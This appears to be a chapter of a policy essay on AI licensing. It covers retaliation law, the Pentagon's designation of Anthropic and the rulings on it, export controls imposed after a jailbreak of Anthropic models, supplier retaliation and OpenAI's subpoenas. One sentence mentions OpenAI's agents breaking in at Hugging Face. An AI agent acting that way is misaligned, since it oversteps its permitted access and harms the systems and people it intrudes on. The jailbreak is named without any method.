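The free-speech argument would be strongest against a license to publish a model. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get an export license before posting his encryption code online. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the code was speech and that the license requirement unlawfully restrained it. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the decision isn't binding.

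Humans can't read model weights as programmers read source code, so weights are harder to defend as speech. A license for training would be even safer from this challenge, because it regulates what a company does with its machines before it publishes anything. Developers could still argue that training is a step toward speaking, as buying paper and ink is for a newspaper. The Supreme Court struck down a special Minnesota tax on paper and ink in 1983, but a court might well consider a training run of $10^{26}$ operations more dangerous than printing a newspaper.

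## Regulatory retaliation: the legal test, the cases and the safeguards

A company that fights a licensing law may later need a license from the officials it fought. If they refuse because of its lobbying, that is regulatory retaliation, because they are punishing the company for its speech. The Constitution forbids this, but the company has to prove the officials' motive. Two courts have ruled on such a claim by Anthropic and reached opposite conclusions from mostly the same events.

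### What a company has to prove

The First Amendment protects companies' lobbying and public speech. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took a materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, stated the test this way in an opinion that Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes. Courts on the West Coast word the second part differently, asking whether the action would discourage "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again.

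Causation decides many of these cases, because officials often have more than one reason for what they do. The Supreme Court set out a test for mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Doyle, an Ohio teacher, had told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. He had also made obscene gestures at two students. The school board cited both incidents when it declined to renew his contract. The Court held that Doyle had to show that his speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The burden then shifted to the board, which could still win by proving that it would have made the same decision without it. The board later proved this, and Doyle lost.

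An agency in the board's position must show that it would have made the same decision without the speech, not just that it could have. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied on this distinction when she ruled for Anthropic in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Officials can also retaliate through other companies. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services in 2018. According to the National Rifle Association, after a school shooting in Parkland, Florida, that year, she told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook some of their unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may not use their power over other businesses to punish or silence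 a group, though they may criticize it as harshly as they like.

An AI licensing office would have the same indirect power. Instead of refusing a critic's application, an official could hint to the critic's cloud provider that its own license would go more smoothly without that customer. The NRA's victory also shows how little a winner may get. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. (The department she ran now houses New York's new AI office.)

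The government has more freedom to respond to speech as a customer than as a regulator. When it drops a contractor over something the contractor said, courts weigh the value of the speech against the agency's interest in running its operations well. A licensing office doesn't buy anything from its applicants, so it would struggle to claim this extra freedom.

### Why discretion hides the motive

Suppose a developer testifies against the licensing office's budget. Three months later, the office refuses the developer's application, saying that the forecast of the model's capabilities is unconvincing. Such forecasts are always somewhat unconvincing, so the stated reason is probably true, but it may also be an excuse. Under *Mt. Healthy*, the office wins if it proves that it would have refused the application even without the testimony. A broad safety standard makes this much easier to prove,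 because every model has flaws and an official who wants a lawful reason to refuse can find one.

The developer's best evidence would be a rival that kept quiet, submitted an equally weak forecast and got its license. With only five to ten American companies at the frontier, such a rival may not exist. If one does, the office will probably keep the rival's application confidential.

Delay is expensive for a developer with idle chips, and it is even harder to challenge than a refusal, because an office that has not decided an application has given no reason for a judge to examine.

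The Supreme Court recognized this problem in 1988 in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer*. Lakewood, Ohio, had let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending boxes on public property, and on what terms. The Court struck down that discretion even though there was no evidence that the mayor had abused it. It reasoned that without standards an official can too easily invent a reason for a decision after making it, and that publishers may soften their coverage to protect their permits. The ruling covers licenses closely connected to expression, so it would apply more readily to a license to publish a model's weights than to a license to train the model.

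### The cases

Five episodes since 2025 are candidates for retaliation or useful comparisons:

| Company | What it had said or done | What followed | Who acted | Reason given | Comparable firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early 2026 | Publicly refused two military uses of its models | Exclusion from defense work; a ban across federal agencies | The president and the Pentagon | Risk to military systems | OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms and got a contract |
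| Anthropic, June 2026 | Supported regulation; sued the Pentagon; declined to withdraw a model | Export controls on two models | Commerce Department | A jailbreak | No controls on other models with similar abilities |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and others, September 2026 | Took various positions | An investigation | Federal Trade Commission | AI safety | Several laboratories face the same inquiry |
| Meta, July 2025 | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice | Notice of closer scrutiny for non-signers | European Commission | Less information about how they comply | Signers get simpler supervision |
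| Nvidia, 2025–2026 | Fought limits on chip exports | Withdrawal of one rule; approval of some sales to China | Trump administration | Trade and technology policy | AMD got similar relief |

#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon case is the best documented. The dispute concerned military uses of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic favors regulation, so the case does not directly test whether officials punish companies for opposing licensing. It does show what evidence of motive looks like and how judges treat it.

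American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon nevertheless gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

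The private negotiations stayed polite as the public argument intensified. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in January that covered the dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons, and discussed them in a newspaper interview in February. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave him three days to accept the terms. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon would otherwise either name Anthropic a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

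The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and called the company's people "Leftwing nut jobs". Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defense. He signed the formal designation four days later. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures. The company estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they took full effect.

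Hegseth had used two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a separate court. In March, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her, and on August 27 she ruled against the government. Her main evidence was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought that officials who feared sabotage would not have written that email.

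The Pentagon argued that it would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, but Lin found that it hadn't proved this. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a supply-chain risk. Its lawyers also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. By that argument, the danger would have remained even if Anthropic had signed.

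On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, drew the opposite conclusion from the same history. Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still awarded it a large contract. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published his January essay, and acted only after the company rejected a term that the department considered essential. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post. He saw no causal connection between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, so the Pentagon did not have to prove that it would have acted without the advocacy.

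Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She therefore did not decide the free-speech claim. Of the four judges who have ruled on the designations, one found retaliation, two rejected the claim and one did not decide it.

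Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the Pentagon didn't mind Anthropic's general views. It is weaker evidence about the public quarrel in February, because Amodei refused the terms and criticized them in the same statement. To tell whether the Pentagon was reacting to the refusal or the criticism, we would need to compare Anthropic with a supplier that refused quietly. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other vendor had raised its concerns. OpenAI agreed to "any lawful purpose", according to *At the heart of Anthropic’s clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026), so its better treatment fits both explanations.

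The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence of punishment. A dispute over contract terms explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a company that sews army uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounting department. Lin reviewed this wider ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from defense procurement.

The two laws also differ. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the supplier's motive. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as saying he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble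 intentions". Both outcomes could therefore stand, even though the judges disagreed about motive.

Both rulings are in effect for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to keep complying with the surviving designation, even though Lin permanently blocked the other. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on November 18.

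Under Katsas's approach, a licensing agency could defeat many retaliation claims by making a demand first. If a developer rejects a license condition and publicly explains why, the agency can cite the rejection as its reason for acting against the developer. A company that opposes a rule on principle will often also refuse to comply with it, so its speech and conduct will be hard to separate.

#### The export controls of June 2026

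Three months after the designation, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon litigation, says these controls may have been another punishment. It stresses that the government did not restrict comparable models.

Kahn reports a good deal of hostility toward Anthropic within the administration. Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic" at a congressional hearing in April. During the June dispute, one administration official mocked the company for calling its product dangerous and then objecting when the government got involved. Amodei told his staff in March that officials disliked Anthropic because it hadn't donated to Trump or praised him, and because it supported AI regulation. Kahn thinks he was probably right. If so, Anthropic suffered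 for supporting regulation, which is the reverse of what opponents of licensing fear.

But officials had other reasons to act in June. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak, and *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive raised it with the Treasury secretary. Before imposing the controls, the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Amodei declined. Two weeks later, officials also asked OpenAI to limit a release, although its president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to MAGA Inc., Trump's political committee. Commerce lifted most of the controls once Anthropic had a better filter.

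Retaliation for speech is therefore possible but unproven. Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model is enough to explain why Commerce sent it a letter, but not why the department sent nothing to developers whose models could do the same work. The department's internal messages about those other models would be the most useful evidence, and a court case is the most likely way for them to become public. Lutnick withdrew the license requirement before any judge ruled on his motive.

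#### Investigations and extra scrutiny

On September 30, 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories. An investigation can be a punishment even if the agency finds nothing, because the company has to pay lawyers and hand over documents. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, because she thought the demand was probably retaliation for its reporting on Elon Musk's platform X. The FTC appealed.

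The evidence of retaliation is much weaker in the AI inquiry, which covers companies that disagree about regulation. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so it can't be a response to Amodei's call in September for slower development. The break-in and the summer's other incidents would also have given any consumer-protection agency good reason to ask questions. The evidence of retaliation would be stronger if the FTC later dropped one company and pursued its critics.

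Meta is the closest example of a company facing consequences for rejecting AI rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta wouldn't sign because the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

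The Commission had made clear that a company could decline to sign the code but would then have to show by other means that it obeyed the law. Non-signers could expect more requests for information and for access to test their models because, the Commission explained, it would know less about how they complied. This makes sense, since a regulator needs to ask fewer questions of a company that has already documented its compliance. The same treatment applied to every non-signer, including any that had never criticized the code.

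A regulator could still use that rule to disguise retaliation. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026, so the announcement alone did Meta little harm. To detect a penalty for Kaplan's statement, an observer would compare the requests Meta receives with those sent to a quieter company that also didn't sign. The American test doesn't bind the Commission, but the EU's courts can annul a decision if objective evidence shows that officials used their powers for a purpose other than the stated one, which is also hard to prove.

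#### Nvidia

Nvidia opposed chip licensing loudly and did well. After it attacked the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration withdrew the rule, agreed to license the H20 and later allowed sales of the H200. Nvidia's main setback was the sudden H20 license requirement of April 2025, which cost it billions of dollars. But AMD, which was much quieter in this debate, faced the same requirement for its equivalent chip and got relief at the same time.

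Nvidia's experience shows that a firm can fight licensing without obvious punishment when the president also dislikes the rule. It provides little evidence of what would happen under a president who wanted licensing, because the Biden administration published the Diffusion Rule a week before leaving office and had no time to respond to critics. A Department of Artificial Intelligence like the one Senator Bernie Sanders proposes would be a better test, because it would license the companies that had lobbied against its creation.

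### Companies that keep quiet

Retaliating against one company can be enough to stop others from complaining. Lin thought the government meant to make an example of Anthropic. She noted that Hegseth announced the punishment on social media before making the findings the law required.

There is some evidence that companies fear retaliation. In June 2026 industry representatives told Politico that they were afraid to press the White House to clarify its rules for new models. Companies worried that lobbying too hard could bring export controls or other retaliation. The Next Web's account of that report quotes an adviser to several frontier laboratories: "It feels like they're walking on eggshells a little bit." These people wanted a formal process, so they were holding back a request for clearer rules, not opposition to licensing.

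The testimony is anonymous and comes from people with an interest in portraying the government as arbitrary. But people who fear retaliation would naturally ask for anonymity, and the court files contain similar claims made openly. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared the same treatment without prior findings or process. A group of 38 people who work in AI warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's dangers.

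Those who took part in the litigation also seem to have been cautious. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google "in their personal capacities" and another from four technology trade associations. A company that speaks through an association is harder to single out, though companies also do this to share legal fees.

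The industry still speaks out. Paul Lekas, head of policy at one of those associations, criticized the ad hoc process by name in the same Politico report. Anthropic sued the government, published objections to the June controls and spent millions of dollars on lobbying. Fear of retaliation may affect smaller firms most, because they couldn't survive a few months of lost sales and nobody would notice if they stayed silent.

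### What tariffs and banks show

There are too few AI cases to measure how often officials punish critics, but other systems similar to licensing have produced enough decisions to do so. When the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods, American importers could ask the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative for exemptions. Veljko Fotak, Hye Seung Lee, William Megginson and Jesus Salas studied about 7,000 of these applications in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*.

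Officials approved about 15 percent of them. Companies that had given much more to Republicans (one standard deviation more) had about a one in five chance of approval, while those that had given correspondingly more to Democrats had about a one in ten chance. This pattern is what one would expect if officials rewarded friends and punished opponents, but the study can't rule out every other difference between the two groups, and donating isn't the same as publicly arguing against a rule.

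No single applicant could have proved this. Suppose a company that donated to Democrats applied five times and was refused each time. At the average approval rate of 15 percent, 44 percent of applicants would be refused all five times by chance ($0.85^5$). At the lower rate of 10 percent, 59 percent would be. A judge who saw only this company's file would learn almost nothing from the refusals about which rate it had faced.

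An AI licensing office would produce far fewer decisions. A researcher needs about 200 applications from each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between approval rates of 20 and 10 percent. If companies applied to license 50 training runs a year, split evenly between the two groups, collecting 400 applications would take eight years, or two presidential terms.

Bank supervision is an example of how fear of retaliation can discourage appeals even when the law allows them. Federal agencies inspect banks, usually every 12 to 18 months, and their examiners can lower a bank's rating or demand changes. In 1994 Congress required these agencies to create an appeals process and to protect banks that used it from retaliation. Law professor Julie Andersen Hill found in *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) that banks seldom appealed and seldom won. Reviewers often deferred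 to the examiners, and bankers worried that the examiners would retaliate.

It is rational to worry about retaliation even if it is rare. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million on appeal. The appeal has an expected value of $100,000 before legal fees. A 5 percent chance that annoyed examiners will later cost the bank $2 million cancels that out. Some banks probably also choose not to appeal because the examiners are right, or because the matter can be settled informally. A frontier developer might return to a licensing office several times a year, which would give officials more chances to retaliate than bank examiners have.

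### Safeguards

The law that Hegseth used in the California case already contained several of the protections that supporters of AI licensing propose. It required him to consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available, and notify Congress. Pentagon rules also required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

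Hegseth announced his decision before completing these steps. Neither Michael's memo nor the letters to Congress explained which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued.

Lin held that the procedural errors, which the government conceded, were serious enough to matter. The D.C. Circuit was more lenient about missed steps under the other law. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's petition quotes the majority as finding that an earlier process "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. Excusing missed steps for that reason is a poor way to prevent retaliation, because an official who has already decided to punish a company is the least likely to listen to it. A licensing statute could avoid the problem by making an order void if the agency skips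 a required step.

#### Criteria, reasons and deadlines

Written reasons proved valuable to Anthropic because Michael's remark about the press was some of its best evidence. Future officials can learn to leave such remarks out, so a duty to give reasons works better when the law also lists the permitted grounds for refusal. A company can then challenge a refusal based on any other ground without proving the official's motive.

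Published criteria protect applicants best when an inspector can check them. An inspector can verify whether a developer encrypts its weights, but deciding whether a planned model will be too dangerous takes judgment, and a hostile official can always judge severely. Retaliation is therefore least likely when a license is limited to security conditions and most likely when it depends on forecasts of what a model will be able to do.

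The criteria should also cover comparable companies. Before restricting a model, the office could be required to name others with similar measured abilities and explain why it was treating them differently. In June, Commerce would then have had to address Anthropic's claim about eight other models. The requirement would add little work, because an office that tests models should already have the results.

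A deadline that a court can enforce prevents an official from punishing a company by ignoring its application. But officials could put off the deadline by repeatedly requesting more information. Frances Kelsey did this at the FDA because she had good reason to doubt that thalidomide was safe, but a hostile official could do it to retaliate. The law could allow one such delay and require a second official to approve any more.

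#### Other people in the decision

A separate appeals body helps if its members don't depend on the official whose decision they review. In 2021 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which examines many smaller banks, replaced its internal appeals committee with a more independent office. Its board brought the committee back the next year, after control of the agency had changed. An appeals body for AI would be safer if the statute created it and gave its members fixed terms, though these protect members only if the president can't fire them early.

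Anthropic's draft bill goes further by requiring a judge to approve a suspension before it takes effect. The government would have to make its case before the company lost its customers, whereas Anthropic had to sue after the Pentagon had acted. The judge would also check whether the evidence met the legal standard, which matters more to most companies than the official's motive for seeking the order.

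But judges are cautious about second-guessing security officials. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation during the lawsuit. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Court approval could also take too long in a real emergency. One compromise would let the agency act immediately but make its order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The same limit usually applies to federal judges' emergency orders when the other side had no chance to respond.

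Notifying Congress is a weaker safeguard. Hegseth notified the relevant committees, as the law required, but his letters left out the milder measures Congress had wanted him to consider. A committee led by the president's party may not ask about the omission. Public disclosure is more effective. Fotak and his colleagues could study tariff exemptions because the government published the applications and outcomes. Export licenses are normally confidential, so nobody outside the government can do the same for chip exporters. A licensing office could publish each decision, with its date and reasons, and withhold technical secrets for a few years.

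#### A lighter burden of proof

Congress could also give companies an easier test for proving retaliation than the constitutional one, as it has for federal employees who report wrongdoing. An employee only needs to show that the report contributed to the punishment, and can often do so by showing that the official knew about the report and acted soon afterward. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

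Under a similar rule for license applicants, Anthropic's public statement of February 26 and Hegseth's announcement the next day would probably have been enough to shift the burden to the Pentagon. But a company could criticize the licensing office just before a decision it expected to lose, and then claim retaliation. The office could still defeat that claim by showing that it had refused other applicants with the same flaw. The rule would not help a company that stayed silent out of fear, because the company would have no speech to point to.

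## Retaliation by companies and foreign governments

The First Amendment restrains officials who want to punish a company for lobbying, but it doesn't bind other companies. A chipmaker that dislikes a customer's views on licensing can usually sell to someone else. This is commercial retaliation if the policy position is the reason. The evidence for it ranges from public records to rumor:

| Who bore the cost | What happened | How solid the evidence is | What lay behind it |
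|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's customers | Slower deliveries | Feared; alleged by competitors | Buying from rival chipmakers |
| Anthropic | Nvidia criticized it, then invested in it | Documented | Support for chip export controls |
| Anthropic | Amazon warned officials about its model | Warning reported by several outlets; hostile motive only alleged | A jailbreak |
| Advocacy groups | OpenAI sent them subpoenas | Documented; retaliatory purpose alleged | A lawsuit, or their campaigns |
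| Alex Bores | A political committee spent $8 million against him | Documented | His AI safety law |
| Micron, Nvidia and other chip firms | Chinese bans and investigations | Documented; motive inferred from timing | US export rules |

### When a supplier can punish a customer

A seller that turns away an order normally loses the profit on it, but in a shortage it loses almost nothing, because the next buyer in the queue takes the chips at the same price. The customer that was turned away can lose much more. If a cloud company's 10,000 H100s arrive 90 days late, it misses up to $39 million in rental income at the rate used earlier, $1.80 an hour per chip.

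The threat is weaker if the customer can use another supplier's chips. A developer that already runs its models on Google's or Amazon's chips can shift more work to them, while one whose software depends on Nvidia's programming tools may need months to adapt it.

Customers are also better protected if the supplier has made written commitments. A customer with a fixed delivery date can sue if the supplier misses it. If the supplier instead allocates its stock week by week, it is impossible to tell whether a customer is being punished or is just unlucky, and the supplier does not have to give reasons for its decisions, whereas a government agency usually does.

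American antitrust law helps some of these customers. The Supreme Court has long let manufacturers choose whom they deal with, but it made an exception in *Lorain Journal v. United States* (1951). An Ohio newspaper refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on a new local radio station, and the Court held that this was an illegal attempt to keep a monopoly. A customer that Nvidia punished for buying AMD's chips could make a similar argument, but one punished for supporting export controls probably couldn't, because that punishment wouldn't shut out a competitor.

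### The fear of slow deliveries

In February 2024, during the H100 shortage, The Wall Street Journal reported that some Nvidia customers were hiding their dealings with its rivals. The Journal's main named source was Jonathan Ross, the chief executive of Groq, a startup that designed chips for running trained models. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia is allegedly punishing customers with shipment delays*, he said that many people who met Groq would "disavow" the meeting if Nvidia heard about it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI customers are scared to be seen courting other AI chipmakers* reported Nvidia's reply that it tries to allocate supply fairly and offers waiting customers other access to computing power.

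Scott Herkelman, a former head of AMD's graphics business, went further, calling Nvidia a "GPU cartel" and claiming that it had learned not to put its threats in writing and simply didn't ship some orders. Tom's Hardware's *Former AMD GPU head accuses Nvidia of being a 'GPU cartel'* notes that he had also managed Nvidia's gaming-card business, but he left that job in 2015, long before the shortage.

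Both men had competed with Nvidia, and neither identified a customer whose order Nvidia had delayed. Ross's remark is evidence of fear, but customers could fear delays even if none occurred. Nvidia's largest customers don't behave as if they were afraid. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design their own AI chips and still buy Nvidia's. OpenAI announced a huge order with AMD in October 2025, and Nvidia still invested in OpenAI a few months later. The fear is more plausible among small buyers, whose business Nvidia could lose with little effect on its sales.

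French and US competition authorities have investigated Nvidia, but neither inquiry is known to have found that it delayed an order as punishment. French officials raided its local offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported the following July that they were preparing charges. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia penalized buyers that didn't use its chips exclusively. Nvidia said it won customers on merit.

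Ross is now unlikely to add to his account. Nvidia has since licensed Groq's technology and hired him, according to Sacra's *Groq's differentiation threatened by Nvidia*. Senators Warren and Blumenthal wrote to Nvidia about the deal.

### Has a stance on licensing cost anyone chips or money?

The delivery allegations concern customers who considered other suppliers. Anthropic's case is a better test of whether suppliers punish policy positions, because the company has repeatedly asked the government to restrict Nvidia's sales to China.

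Nvidia responded harshly when Anthropic argued for a tighter Diffusion Rule in April 2025. Anthropic had mentioned smugglers who hid chips in fake pregnancy bellies and among live lobsters, and Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". In June, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said he disagreed with almost everything Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said about AI.

Five months later, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft pledged up to $5 billion, and Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft's cloud, running on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic still criticized chip exports after the deal. In January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

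Anthropic has continued to get Nvidia chips. Its filing for a stock market listing discloses agreements, made between May and October 2026, to rent them from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a direct competitor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the cost at up to $120.5 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report of another $86 billion for Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Nvidia has invested in both, so it had some influence it could have used to keep chips from Anthropic.

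This is good evidence against the claim that Nvidia generally withholds chips from its critics. But Anthropic is an unusual critic because it had trained its models largely on Google's and Amazon's chips, so punishing it would have driven a large customer back to Nvidia's competitors. A startup with $50 million and no other supplier would be a more informative case, but it would also be much less likely to criticize Nvidia publicly.

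Microsoft called for licensing frontier models in May 2023, when Nvidia's H100s were hardest to get, and Meta did not. The research firm Omdia estimated that each company received about 150,000 H100s that year, more than any other customer. This comparison gives no sign that Nvidia penalized Microsoft for its position, but it is crude, since both companies were enormous buyers and Nvidia hadn't made an issue of licensing models.

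No company is publicly reported to have lost chips, a contract or an investor because of its stance on licensing. Suppliers have cut customers off for other reasons. In June 2025, with less than a week's notice, Anthropic withdrew most of the direct access to Claude models that Windsurf, a coding startup, had been paying for. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. A supplier could similarly cut off a customer over a disagreement about a bill in Congress.

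Anthropic appears to worry that it could face retaliation itself. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company warned investors in its S-1 filing that the big cloud companies, which sell competing models, might favor their own products when allocating computing capacity. It also listed disagreements over its political and social positions as a risk. These warnings don't show that retaliation has happened, and they are only weak evidence that Anthropic fears it, because lawyers fill such filings with every risk they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits.

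### Amazon's warning in June 2026

A partner can also harm an AI developer by reporting problems with its models to the government. The day before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told senior officials about the jailbreak its researchers had found.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the flaw. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials scheduled to discuss something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. When Jassy spoke to Bessent that day, he stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

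That version comes from people familiar with Amazon, who would want the call to sound casual. Axios reports in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. Axios adds that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, so Amazon wasn't alone in pressing for action. Amazon has not confirmed the conversations. Its spokesperson said only that governments often "seek our counsel on potential security risks". This suggests that officials asked first, but Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the subject himself.

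Amazon hasn't published the report it shared. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read a copy from Anthropic and told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. She said the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. Anthropic chose her to read it, but she is a specialist, and her description fits Anthropic's own tests of other models.

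Gizmodo gives reasons to suspect that Amazon had a commercial motive. Amazon designs AI chips and wants Anthropic to use them, but Anthropic also works with a rival chip supplier. Amazon has also started selling AI agents that find and fix security flaws, which is what Anthropic says Mythos does best.

But Amazon had a strong financial incentive not to hurt Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company, and according to Fortune (2026), that stake accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon marked up its Anthropic stock by $50.5 billion in the second quarter, so losing a tenth of that gain would have cost it about $5 billion. Anthropic had also agreed in April to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years. A few security products would have to sell extraordinarily well to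 make up for the damage to such a large customer.

Kahn (2026), in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, also thinks the commercial theories make little sense, but he wants Amazon to explain what Jassy said and how he compared Anthropic's models with others. He calls the outcome "a licensing regime by another name". None of the accounts suggests that Amazon acted because of Anthropic's views on regulation. The most likely explanation is that Amazon reported a flaw it thought was serious and didn't expect officials to react as they did.

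A licensing system would need companies to make such reports, because the customer checks described earlier rely on cloud providers telling the government about worrying behavior. A provider may keep quiet if it fears being called a snitch, a label Amazon's own employees joked about. The danger is that the office acts on a tip without testing it. Besides the comparison with similar models suggested earlier, a statute could require the office to show the developer the complaint before restricting anything. A false or exaggerated report would then do much less harm.

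### OpenAI's subpoenas

Advocacy groups can't easily afford lawyers, which makes them vulnerable to legal pressure. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News.

Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinnertime with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode is a small group that cosponsored California's SB 53. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with legislators and former OpenAI employees, along with documents about the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI's subpoena to his group asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. He later said the subpoena had made it hard for the group to get insurance.

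OpenAI said it needed the documents for its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. Kwon also said OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53.

The lawsuit explains much of this, since Encode had entered the case and several of the other groups had campaigned against the restructuring rather than for AI laws. A company that suspects a rival of secretly paying its critics may ask about it in court. But the lawsuit is a poor explanation for requests about SB 53, which had nothing to do with OpenAI's corporate form, unless OpenAI had reason to think Musk was behind the bill. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI executive, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

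The subpoenas and the burden they placed on the groups are well documented, but OpenAI's intent to punish the groups remains an allegation. The innocent explanation would be more convincing if OpenAI had asked only about Musk and his money.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The motive is clearest in the campaign against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. In November 2025 Leading the Future, the political network backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, named him its first target, citing his work on AI legislation. He was running for Congress in a Manhattan district that Democrats almost always win, so the June primary effectively decided the seat.

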